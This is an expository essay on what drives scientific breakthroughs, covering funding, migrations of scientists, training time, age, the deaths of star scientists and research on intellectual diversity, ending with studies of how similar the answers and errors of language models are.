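A study by Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2007) compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one. The two groups should have been about equally able, so any later difference in output probably came from the grant. Winners published slightly more, and the gain was larger for younger scientists. This is a much better comparison than a national trend, but it measures only the effect of winning a particular NIH grant. Many who missed one may have found money elsewhere or won on a later attempt. If so, the difference between the groups would understate what science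 gains when total funding rises.

Rising costs may have absorbed part of the increase. If the supply of trained scientists cannot grow quickly, laboratories compete for them and bid up their pay. According to the figures available to Freeman and Van Reenen, the NIH budget rose over the five years by 76 percent after adjusting for consumer prices but by 66 percent after adjusting for biomedical research prices. Research therefore became about 6 percent more expensive relative to other goods, too little to explain why output did not visibly jump.

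The doubling is a weak test of how workforce growth affects conceptual breakthroughs. Money grew far more than headcount, and 18 percent more postdocs should bring at most about 18 percent more breakthroughs if everything else stays the same, or about 7 percent more with a λ of 0.4. If biomedical research normally makes ten breakthroughs in five years, chance alone would often move that number by three in either direction, so nobody could tell an extra 1.8 from an extra 0.7, or from none. There is also no otherwise identical country that kept its medical budget steady to compare with the United States. Recognition is slow too. The average delay before a Nobel Prize is now about twenty-five years, so a prizewinning discovery from 2002 would on average win around 2027.

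### Soviet mathematicians in America

The collapse of the Soviet Union gives a cleaner test because it brought an influx of scientists that affected some American researchers much more than others. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, studied 336 Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States, where about 29,000 mathematicians had been active. The newcomers were only about 1 percent of the total, but between 1992 and 2008 they published an average of 27 papers each, compared with 7 for the Americans.

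For decades, Soviet authorities had restricted travel and opened letters from abroad, and Soviet and American mathematics had developed separately. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. American specialists in integral equations therefore faced many new rivals after 1992, while American statisticians faced almost none.

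Borjas and Doran measured each American mathematician's exposure by how closely the fields of their earlier papers matched those of Soviet mathematics. They then compared how the output of more and less exposed Americans changed after 1992. Few people had expected the Soviet collapse, so the Americans had not chosen their fields with Soviet competition in mind. The comparison also removes lasting differences between individuals and changes that affected all mathematicians alike. The results were similar when Borjas and Doran allowed each field to have its own trend.

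Americans whose fields overlapped more with Soviet research became less productive. An American whose fields matched the Soviet pattern perfectly would have published about 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years than one whose fields were unrelated to it, a loss equal to a third of the average American's output. Actual losses were mostly smaller because nobody's work matched perfectly. Among the ten most prolific Americans, the highest correlation with the Soviet pattern was 0.63.

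The most highly cited papers are more informative about breakthroughs. After 1992 the most exposed quarter of Americans wrote about a fifth fewer papers in the top 10 percent for citations. For the top 1 percent the estimated fall was about a tenth, which could easily be chance, so it is unclear whether the very best work suffered. The highly exposed Americans who wrote papers with an émigré had neither a fall nor a rise in highly cited papers.

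Younger mathematicians were the most likely to stop publishing, and they were more likely to move if their university hired an émigré. Americans of all ages who left such a university typically went to one that did far less research. Doctoral students with a Soviet adviser later published more than other students, but only about 3 percent of students had one. Students whose American advisers worked in Soviet-style fields published less, and by a rough calculation their losses outweighed the gains of those with Soviet advisers.

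Borjas and Doran estimated how many papers the Americans would have written without the newcomers, to see whether American mathematics as a whole gained. For 1992–1999, they projected each person's output from their earlier career. For the longer period, they used a model of all the years and removed the effect of exposure to the newcomers.

| Papers per year | 1992–1999 | 1992–2008 |
|---|---|---|
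| Expected from Americans without the émigrés | 9,482 | 7,547 |
| Written by Americans | 8,875 | 7,399 |
| Written by émigrés in the United States | 371 | 432 |
| Difference between actual total and expected | −236 | +284 |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and Borjas and Doran conclude that the émigrés filled the gap left by the Americans without greatly enlarging the total. That is a fair reading of the 1990s, but the longer period is less clear. The best estimate for that period is that about two-thirds of the émigrés' papers were a net gain. The margin of error is roughly 330 papers either way, which includes both no gain and a gain equal to all of their papers.

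The losses probably occurred because the number of jobs hardly changed. Federal funding for university mathematics fell slightly in the 1990s after adjusting for inflation. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations to help pay for Soviet mathematicians, and all refused. In 1991, 12 percent of new American doctorates in mathematics were unemployed, a rate the American Mathematical Society blamed partly on highly qualified immigrants. Journals also had limited space, so mathematicians in countries that received few émigrés still had to compete with Soviet authors for publication in international journals. Borjas and Doran compared countries and found that competition for jobs and competition for publication both mattered.

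The study is therefore a weaker test of the effect of a larger workforce than it first appears, because if the number of posts is fixed, a new arrival takes a post that someone else would have held, and the number of working mathematicians stays about the same. The result shows that additional talented people add little when a field has no room for them, but not what they would have added if American universities had created 336 new posts. Similar displacement could occur if an AI developer added many AI researchers but no computing power for their experiments.

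Paper counts also leave out some of what the Americans gained. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990. Even papers from before the collapse received a share about 40 percent above trend, although many had long been available in translation.

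### German Jewish chemists

An earlier migration had a more encouraging result. After 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists from German universities, and some of them went to the United States. In *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger compared American patents in the émigré chemists' fields with those in the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' fields and stayed higher into the 1950s, according to NBER's *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

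This difference could be misleading if the émigrés moved into fields where American invention was about to grow quickly anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore also used the fields where dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they could not have been choosing a subject to suit the American market. They again found a substantial increase.

The gain came from new researchers who entered the émigrés' fields, not from established American inventors becoming more productive. This agrees with the Soviet case more than the headline results suggest, since established American mathematicians did not gain from their new colleagues either. The difference is that chemistry had room for newcomers. The émigrés often struggled to find university posts because of antisemitism, according to a Cato Institute summary of the study, but inventors do not need a university post to apply for a patent, and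 the number of patents is not fixed.

The 31 percent may overstate the gain to chemistry as a whole. If the new researchers would otherwise have worked in a neighbouring branch of chemistry, some of the additional patents in the émigrés' fields replaced patents elsewhere. Comparing fields cannot measure how many. Patents measure innovation in chemistry unusually well, according to the summary from the Cato Institute, but they count useful inventions rather than new concepts.

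For Germany, the same migration was a sudden loss. Borjas and Doran describe two studies by Fabian Waldinger of the scientists who stayed. Doctoral students did worse after leading scientists left their departments, but the colleagues those scientists left behind remained as productive as before. The main loss was in training. One distinguished scientist may influence many careers, but counts the same as anyone else in a tally of researchers.

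## Training time, age and newcomers

Doctoral students need experienced scientists to bring them to the frontier of a field, and reaching it now takes longer. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008), the economist Benjamin Jones (not Charles Jones, who worked with Bloom) notes that no scientist is born knowing what earlier scientists discovered. He argues that anyone who wants to stand on the shoulders of giants must therefore first climb up their backs, and that the climb gets harder as knowledge accumulates.

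### The burden of knowledge

Newcomers can study longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or they can learn a narrower subject and rely on colleagues for the rest. Jones gives the microprocessor as an example of the second. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin, who joined them, was probably the only person in the world who did, according to a history that Jones quotes.

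Jones looked for both responses in 2.1 million American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 areas of technology he examined. To measure specialisation, he checked how often people who patented alone changed fields between consecutive patents. These changes became about 6 percent less likely each decade. He also found birth dates for about 56,000 inventors by matching their names and postcodes to public records. Their average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade.

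The figure for age is the least certain. The matched inventors were not a random sample. Jones also counted only people whose first recorded patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, because older people might have earlier patents that the data do not include. Among people whose first recorded patent came after 35, he found no upward trend.

He then compared fields by estimating how much knowledge lay behind their patents. He followed each patent's citations back to earlier patents, then followed theirs, and counted all the patents he reached. In fields where this count was higher, teams were bigger and lone inventors changed fields less often. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. But inventors in nearly every field got their first patent at about 29, whether they worked on organic chemistry or furniture.

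Jones explains this with a model in which people choose their field partly by what it pays. Fewer people enter a field that is harder to learn, so its members face less competition and earn more from their ideas. People choose between fields until all of them pay equally well, after allowing for the cost of training. They then study for about the same time in every field, so those in harder fields have to specialise more.

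Each of these trends could have another cause. For example, expensive equipment may require bigger teams, and a shortage of permanent posts may keep young scientists in training. Together, the trends are better evidence that the amount to learn has grown than any one of them is alone. If that amount had stayed the same, longer study should have made people broader, but they became more specialized.

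The burden also affects how fast technology can grow. In Jones's model, the exponent φ in the idea production function has two parts:

φ = χ − β × s

Here χ (chi) is the effect that existing ideas would have on researchers if their expertise stayed equally broad. When technology improves by 1 percent, the next generation's expertise becomes s percent narrower, and each 1 percent of narrowing lowers a researcher's output by β percent. Suppose χ is 0.5, λ is 1 and research effort grows 4 percent a year. Without narrowing, technology grows 8 percent a year in the long run. If s is 0.8 and β is 1, φ falls to −0.3 and technology grows only about 3 percent a year.

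From outside, this looks the same as a field running out of easy ideas, even if plenty of ideas remain. Jones says the burden could explain why research output per person has fallen, or could add to the effect of ideas that really are harder to find. His patent data cannot show how much each contributed to the fall in productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured.

Jones points out that a new paradigm in Kuhn's sense may lighten the burden on newcomers by simplifying what they have to learn. Chemists once explained burning by the release of phlogiston. After Antoine Lavoisier explained it by oxygen, students no longer needed to master the older theory and the adjustments made to defend it. A conceptual breakthrough may therefore raise the output of everyone who enters the field later, whereas an ordinary result adds slightly to what they must learn.

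Better teaching could help too. Nintil argues that academic training takes far longer than it needs to, partly because students struggle to find the right things to learn, and suggests an encyclopaedia of science that experts keep up to date. Such changes would let a field get more research from its existing staff.

### The age at which scientists make discoveries

Longer training should delay major discoveries, and Jones (2008) reports in *Age and Great Invention* that Nobel laureates and great inventors now do their best work later in life than their predecessors did a century ago. They achieve much less when young and do not make up for it after middle age, so their most productive period has become shorter. The change closely follows the rising age at which they receive their doctorates. According to Nintil, laureates who did their prize-winning research after 1995 were 44 on average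 at the time, and slightly younger in physics.

Nobel laureates are a biased sample because the committees do not award prizes posthumously, so a scientist who makes a discovery at 65 may not live long enough to win. Laureates' age at discovery has risen, and this bias probably makes the increase look smaller than it is, because the wait for a prize has lengthened and late discoverers are now less likely to survive it.

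The trend has not been constant. *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (2011) found that Nobel laureates' ages at discovery varied much more over time than between fields. Within each field, ages changed along with training and the share of prize-winning work that was theoretical. The changes were especially large in physics, where they coincided with the arrival of quantum mechanics.

This fits the idea that a revolution lowers the burden. Nintil suggests that when old theories stop working, older physicists lose the advantage of experience, because their sense of what is promising comes from the old theories. Theory also needs less equipment and less detailed knowledge than experiment, so a young person can contribute sooner. However, young scientists do not always lead new fields. Nintil describes a study of bacteriology between 1877 and 1898, when the field was forming, which found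 that middle-aged scientists made most of the important discoveries.

Age matters less for ordinary success. Studies of whole careers find that a scientist's most cited paper is about equally likely to be any of their papers, from first to last. Highly cited papers tend to come in a run lasting about four years, and most scientists have only one such run. Even in mathematics, reputedly a young person's subject, Stephen Cole found no link between age and either publications or citations.

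Scientists also have to wait longer to run their own projects. The average recipient of a first R01 grant from the NIH was 35.7 years old in 1980 and 43 in 2016. Someone who retires at 65 would therefore have about 22 years as an independent researcher instead of 29. Most scientists do research before then, but usually on problems that a senior scientist has chosen. The longer wait could therefore hold back new concepts more than it holds back ordinary output.

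The burden of knowledge explains only part of why American scientists are older on average than they used to be. According to research that Nintil quotes, the main cause since the 1990s is that the baby boomers have grown older. In 1994, universities also stopped forcing professors to retire at 70, and the later retirements that followed account for about 8 percent of the increase in scientists' average age.

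### Whether older scientists resist new theories

Max Planck, whose work began quantum theory, thought that a new scientific truth usually gains acceptance because its opponents die and younger scientists grow up with the idea, and rarely because the opponents are persuaded. If he was right, a field's ability to adopt a new concept depends more on how quickly its scientists are replaced than on how many it has.

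David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the claim in 1978 using the reception of Darwin's theory. According to Nintil's summary, ten years after *On the Origin of Species*, 50 of the 67 scientists in the sample had accepted that species evolve. Those who accepted it were 39.6 years old on average, and those who still rejected it were 48.1. But ages varied so much within both groups that age explained less than 10 percent of the variation in who accepted the theory. Among those who accepted it, older scientists took no longer to do so than younger ones. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, instead gives the sample as 78 scientists and says that age had no influence at all.

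The speed of the change is at least as damaging to Planck's claim. Three-quarters of the sample accepted evolution within a decade, and a field could not replace that many of its members in ten years unless it was growing very fast.

Later cases are similar. Older geologists accepted plate tectonics sooner than younger ones, according to Hektoen International. They may have had less to lose, because an established scientist's career can survive backing a theory that fails. In the 1960s some chemists believed they had discovered a new form of water, called polywater, but their samples turned out to be contaminated. Young scientists were no more likely than older ones to believe in polywater.

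Nintil also describes a much larger study, covering nearly 4,000 scientists and 28 scientific controversies from 1543 to the 1960s, in which age did matter. Scientists younger than the average were 1.6 times as likely to support the new idea, and opponents were on average 14.6 years older than supporters. The effect was strongest for Freud's psychoanalysis, where the correlation between age and acceptance was −0.5, and close to zero for some other controversies.

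Planck's claim therefore holds to some extent on average, but not in every case. Psychoanalysis also shows that being open to new ideas is different from judging them well. Many of Freud's central claims have not survived, so the older doctors who resisted them were not just slow to accept new ideas.

Trying a new idea is also different from accepting a theory that others have worked out. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya searched the text of nearly all biomedical papers since 1946 for recently introduced terms, which they treated as signs of new ideas. Younger researchers used such ideas more often. Nintil puts the figures at about 22 percent for people starting their careers and 15 percent for those forty years in. The papers most likely to use new ideas had a young first author and an experienced last author, who usually heads the laboratory. That result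 counts against replacing older scientists wholesale.

Some recent work uses the disruption index to study how scientists change with age, but it has the same problems as the index itself. For example, young and old scientists may cite differently, which could affect their scores even if their ideas were equally new.

### When leading life scientists die early

Planck's remark also suggests that a dominant scientist may hold back a field without rejecting any particular theory. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested this by studying what happened after such scientists died. They identified 452 scientists, from about 13,000 elite life scientists in the United States, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Half were 61 or younger at death.

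To define a star's field, Azoulay and colleagues took each paper from the star's last five years on which he or she was the last author. They used PubMed, the US government's database of medical research, to list the papers most similar to it in title, abstract and subject keywords, and treated each list as a small subfield. The method does not use citations or co-authorship, so it does not favour the star's friends. It produced 3,076 subfields, which averaged about 76 papers each at the time of the star's death.

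For comparison, they looked for papers in the same journal and year whose last author was a star who went on living. They kept those with a similar number of authors and citations if the two stars were within five years of each other in age. For a 1998 paper on yeast by Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, they found ten matches, including one on the hepatitis C virus. This gave them about 31,000 comparison subfields in total. Before the deaths, the subfields in the two groups were about the same size and their output was changing at about the same rate, so a later difference probably came from the death.

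The table shows how output changed in the subfields that lost a star, relative to those that did not.

| Papers in the subfield | Change after the star's death |
|---|---|
| By the star's past co-authors | −21% |
| By everyone else | +9% |
| By everyone else, in the less-cited half of all papers | about 0 |
| By everyone else, in the top 5% for citations but not the top 1% | +26% |
| By everyone else, in the top 1% for citations | +38% |

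Past co-authors had written only about 11 of every 100 papers, so their decline removed roughly two papers per 100, while the increase among others added nearly eight. The overall gain of about 5 percent could be due to chance. The gain in highly cited papers is much clearer, but its size is uncertain. For the top 1 percent, the margin of error runs from about 17 to 61 percent, and Nintil finds the estimate suspiciously large.

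Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang (2010) had found that a star's co-authors published less after the death, especially those who worked on similar topics. Their study followed only co-authors, so it could not separate the effect of losing a colleague from the effect of losing the star's ideas. The increase among other scientists suggests that the subjects still had good questions. Waldinger's finding that German scientists remained productive after leading colleagues left is consistent with the decline among co-authors, because people in the same department often do not work together.

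The new papers came mainly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive, not from the star's established rivals. Many of these outsiders were experienced scientists from other subfields. They worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere and built less on the star's papers.

These outsiders' papers did not score especially high on the disruption index, and Azoulay and colleagues describe the change as many small revolutions that left earlier approaches in place. The study is therefore good evidence that a dominant scientist can keep useful ideas out of a subfield, but only indirect evidence about conceptual breakthroughs.

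It also gives little support to the usual reading of Planck, in which old scientists block new ideas. Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. When the oldest stars died, their subfields changed little, perhaps because outsiders no longer expected to have to challenge them.

### What keeps outsiders away

The stars rarely had formal power over their subfields. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH panel that reviewed grant applications, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think their reputations were enough to discourage outsiders. When a star with more citations than the median died, the number of papers by scientists who had not worked with the star rose by 13 percent, compared with 4 percent when a less-cited star died.

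Even the death of a highly cited star did not always open a subfield to other scientists. Their output rose by about 22 percent where papers in the subfield had been relatively varied, but by only 7 percent where the papers had closely resembled one another. Entry was also weaker where researchers mostly worked with the same small group of people. Output by other scientists rose by 14 percent where fewer of the star's co-authors sat on NIH panels, and did not rise where more of them did.

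These comparisons are tentative evidence at best, because many of the differences are not statistically significant and subfields with influential co-authors may differ in other ways from those without them. But they all suggest that a group of colleagues can keep protecting a star's approach after the star is gone.

Grant reviewing may discourage newcomers whatever their age. Nintil reports that applicants who have never held an R01 grant have generally been less successful than established ones, but that success rates differ little between age groups. About 16 percent of applicants in the NIH's category for new investigators are over 55. One explanation for newcomers' lower success rate is that applicants have to learn what a particular panel likes, which someone moving in from another field will not know. However, at least two of the NIH's institutes have favoured new applicants.

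Azoulay and colleagues suggest that keeping people out can also be useful, because a young field may progress faster if its members share assumptions and methods long enough to build on them. The prospect of leading a field may also encourage scientists to take the risk of starting one. Azoulay and colleagues decline to say whether society would gain if stars had less influence, and they note that outsiders might have done equally valuable work in their own fields.

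### Growth and turnover

The outsiders who moved into these subfields did not publish more in total than before, because they wrote fewer papers elsewhere. The highly cited work therefore came from scientists changing direction and did not require a larger workforce. A larger workforce would bring the same benefit only if some of the added scientists worked on a subfield's main questions without having learned its leaders' approach.

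Growth makes a field younger. If the number of scientists doubles every fifteen years and everyone stays for forty-five years, about 57 percent are in their first fifteen years of work at any time. If the field stops growing, that share falls to a third. Judging by evidence from biomedical papers, scientists in the growing field are likely to try out more new ideas.

But a young field can still be closed to outsiders. Fields usually expand by training students in the laboratories that already lead them, and those students become the leaders' co-authors. Suppose a subfield has 100 scientists, of whom 11 have worked with its star, and it doubles in size. If all 100 recruits come from the laboratories of the star and close colleagues, more than half of the subfield now has ties to the star's circle. If they come from other subjects, the share falls to 5.5 percent. Both expansions add the same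 number of researchers, but the first could make the subfield harder for outsiders to enter, while the second brings in methods that its members have not tried.

The burden of knowledge limits how distant an outsider's original field can be. Azoulay and colleagues studied tiny subfields, and a biologist who has never published on one aspect of yeast may already know most of what is needed to work on it. Someone from a distant discipline would have much more to learn. Azoulay and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to subjects such as particle physics, where newcomers need access to expensive equipment, or pure mathematics, where people work alone or in very small groups and may find it easier to change fields.

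## Varied researchers compared with many copies of one model

The outsiders who entered subfields after a star scientist's death brought methods they had learned elsewhere. Copies of a single AI model have the same training, so a thousand of them may add a lot of effort but no new approach. Philosophers and economists worked out much of the relevant theory before such models existed, and several groups have recently measured how similar the models' answers are.

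### Variety and ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page reported the best-known result in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, solvers search for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a ring. Each solver has three step lengths, such as 2, 7 and 11. It checks the value that many places ahead, moves there if the value is higher, and stops when none of its steps reaches a higher value. The next solver then starts from that place, and the group continues until no member can find a higher value.

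Random groups of 10, 20 and even 40 solvers did better on average than groups made up of the best individuals, according to the University of Michigan's *Diverse groups find better solutions to problems, U-M researcher says*. The best solvers tended to use similar steps and got stuck in the same places. Variety here means differences in how people represent and attack a problem, not necessarily in race, gender or age, according to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*.

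Hong and Page also proved a general theorem. It assumes that solvers never make a solution worse, that no solver always finds the best answer alone, and that wherever one gets stuck, someone else in the population can make progress. The groups must also be fairly large, and the population much larger. As the population grows, its best members become more alike, until a group of them is in effect many copies of the single best solver and gets stuck wherever one copy would.

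In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson called these arguments fundamentally flawed. She considered the theorem trivial because its assumptions guarantee that a large random group will find the answer and that a group of copies will not. She also thought the simulation showed only that randomness can help a search, which computer scientists already knew.

Defenders answered the second point by running the same simulation with groups deliberately chosen for their variety. These groups did even better than random ones, so randomness was not the cause. Thompson's point about the theorem is harder to answer. The theorem remains useful as a list of what a varied group needs. The most important condition is that someone in the population can always take the next step, and nobody knows whether this holds for a conceptual breakthrough.

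The simulation also favours variety because its values are random, so a method's success in one place doesn't predict its success in another. When Patrick Grim and others (2019) made neighbouring values more alike, skill carried over from one problem to the next, and groups of the best solvers outperformed varied groups. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the original models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that variety may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

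### Spreading effort across theories

In *Making the Difference*, Page attributes the benefit of variety in problem solving to people combining their methods, not to spreading risk across different approaches. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that spreading risk is valuable too. If every scientist works on the theory most likely to be true, nobody is prepared if it turns out to be false. A field can therefore do better when some of its scientists pursue a theory they think is less likely.

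Suppose a field has 100 scientists and two rival theories. Theory A has a 70 percent chance of being right and theory B has a 30 percent chance. If n people work on the right theory, their chance of establishing it within ten years is 1 − 0.95^n.

| Scientists on A | Scientists on B | Chance that the field finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 70% |
| 77 | 23 | 89% |
| 58 | 42 | 93% |

The last row is the best possible division. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can bring a field close to it even if nobody cares about the field as a whole. A scientist who wants the credit for a discovery has far fewer rivals on B than on A. If everyone working on the successful theory is equally likely to get the credit, about 23 people will choose B for selfish reasons, which gives the middle row.

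Copies of one model would probably all judge A more likely, and they have no career reasons to choose B. But their developer can assign 42 of them to B, which is easier than persuading human scientists to spend ten years on a theory they doubt. A copy assigned to B may still interpret its results in the way that A suggests, however, and the developer can only assign copies to theories that somebody has already thought of.

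How much researchers tell each other also matters. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated scientists choosing between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that, unknown to them, is slightly better. In each round, they test whichever treatment they believe is better and share the results with their contacts. If everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck can lead the whole group to drop the new treatment, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If each scientist hears from only two others, some keep testing the new treatment longer. These groups find the right answer more often but take longer to agree.

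Zollman later gave research on stomach ulcers as a real example. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in stomach tissue, and most researchers gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman also found that stubbornness can preserve variety, as poor communication does, but that a group with both may stay divided far too long.

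Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor (2017) found that communicating less helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, little data in each round and treatments that are nearly equal. In easier cases, more communication is better. AI copies can share every result at once, which could lead them to agree on an early mistake, but a developer could easily separate them into independent groups.

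### What similar researchers add

The cost of similarity depends on whether researchers are pooling their judgments or searching for something. Suppose N people estimate the same quantity and take the average. If each person's error has variance v, and the errors of any two people have correlation r, the variance of the average is

v × (1 + (N − 1)r) ÷ N

Independent people would need to number

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)r)

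to produce an average with the same variance. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the same formula for yes-or-no votes. With r at 0.1, a thousand researchers count as 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about ten. As *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows, the effective number can never exceed 1/r, however many people take part.

| Correlation of errors | 10 researchers | 1,000 researchers | 1,000,000 researchers |
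|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Asking one model the same question repeatedly is close to the case in the bottom row. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings by the same model were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ones, and even unlimited ratings would have been worth fewer than two. The effective number does not measure the quality of each judgment, so two independent opinions from excellent researchers may be worth more than ten from poor ones.

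In a search, one success is enough if someone recognises it. Suppose each attempt has a probability p of finding a new concept. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, 1,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one success, and 5,000 have a 99 percent chance. But every copy may share a blind spot, perhaps because they all learned the same false assumption in training. If there is a 40 percent chance that the concept lies in such a blind spot, the chance of success falls to 38 percent with 1,000 attempts and stays below 60 percent even with a million.

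Adding a second model can then raise the chance of success more than adding any number of copies of the first. If two models have unrelated blind spots of this size, many copies of both would have an 84 percent chance of success, and many copies of five such models would have a 99 percent chance. The gain is much smaller if the models share most of their blind spots.

Research usually involves both finding ideas and judging them. When many copies of one model search for ideas, only one needs to succeed. But if other copies judge those ideas, their shared errors limit how much can be learned from their agreement.

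### Mistakes that models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

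Random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people fall for them too. Errors in the answer key would also make accurate models look more alike, since two good models would give the same true answer and both be marked wrong. These problems probably explain part of the agreement, but they are unlikely to explain a figure nearly twice that expected by chance.

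Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Measures of similarity need to correct for it because two such models that are each right 90 percent of the time agree on at least 81 percent of questions. After this correction, Goel and colleagues still found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

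They also asked nine models to mark other models' answers. The markers gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. One large Qwen model, for example, marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. If copies of a model review each other's research, they may approve the mistakes they all make.

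Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracies would have reached about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

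The correlation could be higher or lower for research judgments, because sorting sentences is very different from judging a new theory and the panel included models as old as GPT-4o. However, the trend Goel and colleagues reported gives no reason to expect that better models' mistakes will be more independent.

### Similar answers to open questions

Questions with many good answers are closer to the search for ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They converted each answer into a list of numbers called an embedding and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. The average similarity among one model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor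 about time, most models compared it to a river.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that two answers to the same request share a subject and a style, which makes their embeddings similar even if the ideas differ. Comparing time to a river and to a thief are different ideas, but such pairs typically have a similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of them score above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the answers they studied are still more alike than answers with different ideas, but by much less than their comparison with answers to unrelated requests suggested.

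Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that *Artificial Hivemind* has no human baseline, and that people have compared time to a river since antiquity. When Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers, they suspected that language models had written most of them.

In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models' answers with a collection of answers by human volunteers. They gave 390 of the requests the volunteers had answered, in 13 languages, to 23 models whose parameters anyone can download.

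| Two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| From the same model | 0.857 |
| From different models | 0.750 |
| From different people | 0.657 |

The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the scores. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between one model and different people hardly changed. They did not report the same check for the smaller gap between different models and different people, so that gap is less certain.

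Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared models released from 2024 to 2026 on 25 measures, including vocabulary, length and layout. Answers from the same model became more alike, while different models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Many of these measures concern how a model writes rather than what it proposes, and differences in layout, for example, help very little in finding new concepts. The overall meaning of different models' answers became more similar.

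The best-known evidence on research ideas comes from *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), in which Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 ideas on each of several topics in language processing. Only about 200 per topic were not duplicates, and new ideas became rarer as the list grew. Nobody has asked 4,000 experts for ideas on one such topic, so the human rate of duplication is unknown.

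Expert reviewers nonetheless rated the AI ideas as more novel than ideas written by human researchers. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out ideas assigned to them, some from AI and some from humans. Ratings of the AI ideas then fell much further than ratings of the human ones, and the earlier advantage disappeared. This suggests that the number of distinct ideas also overstates how many are worth pursuing. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so their results are weak evidence about current systems.

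### Ways to restore variety

Raising a setting called temperature makes a model choose less likely words more often, which can make its output more varied. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) found that people used the most varied vocabulary in two of three tasks, but a version of Gemini 2.5 with a high temperature used a more varied vocabulary than people in the third, a word-association task. However, more varied words may not express more varied ideas, and in Kohli's experiment a higher temperature did not change the correlation between judges' errors.

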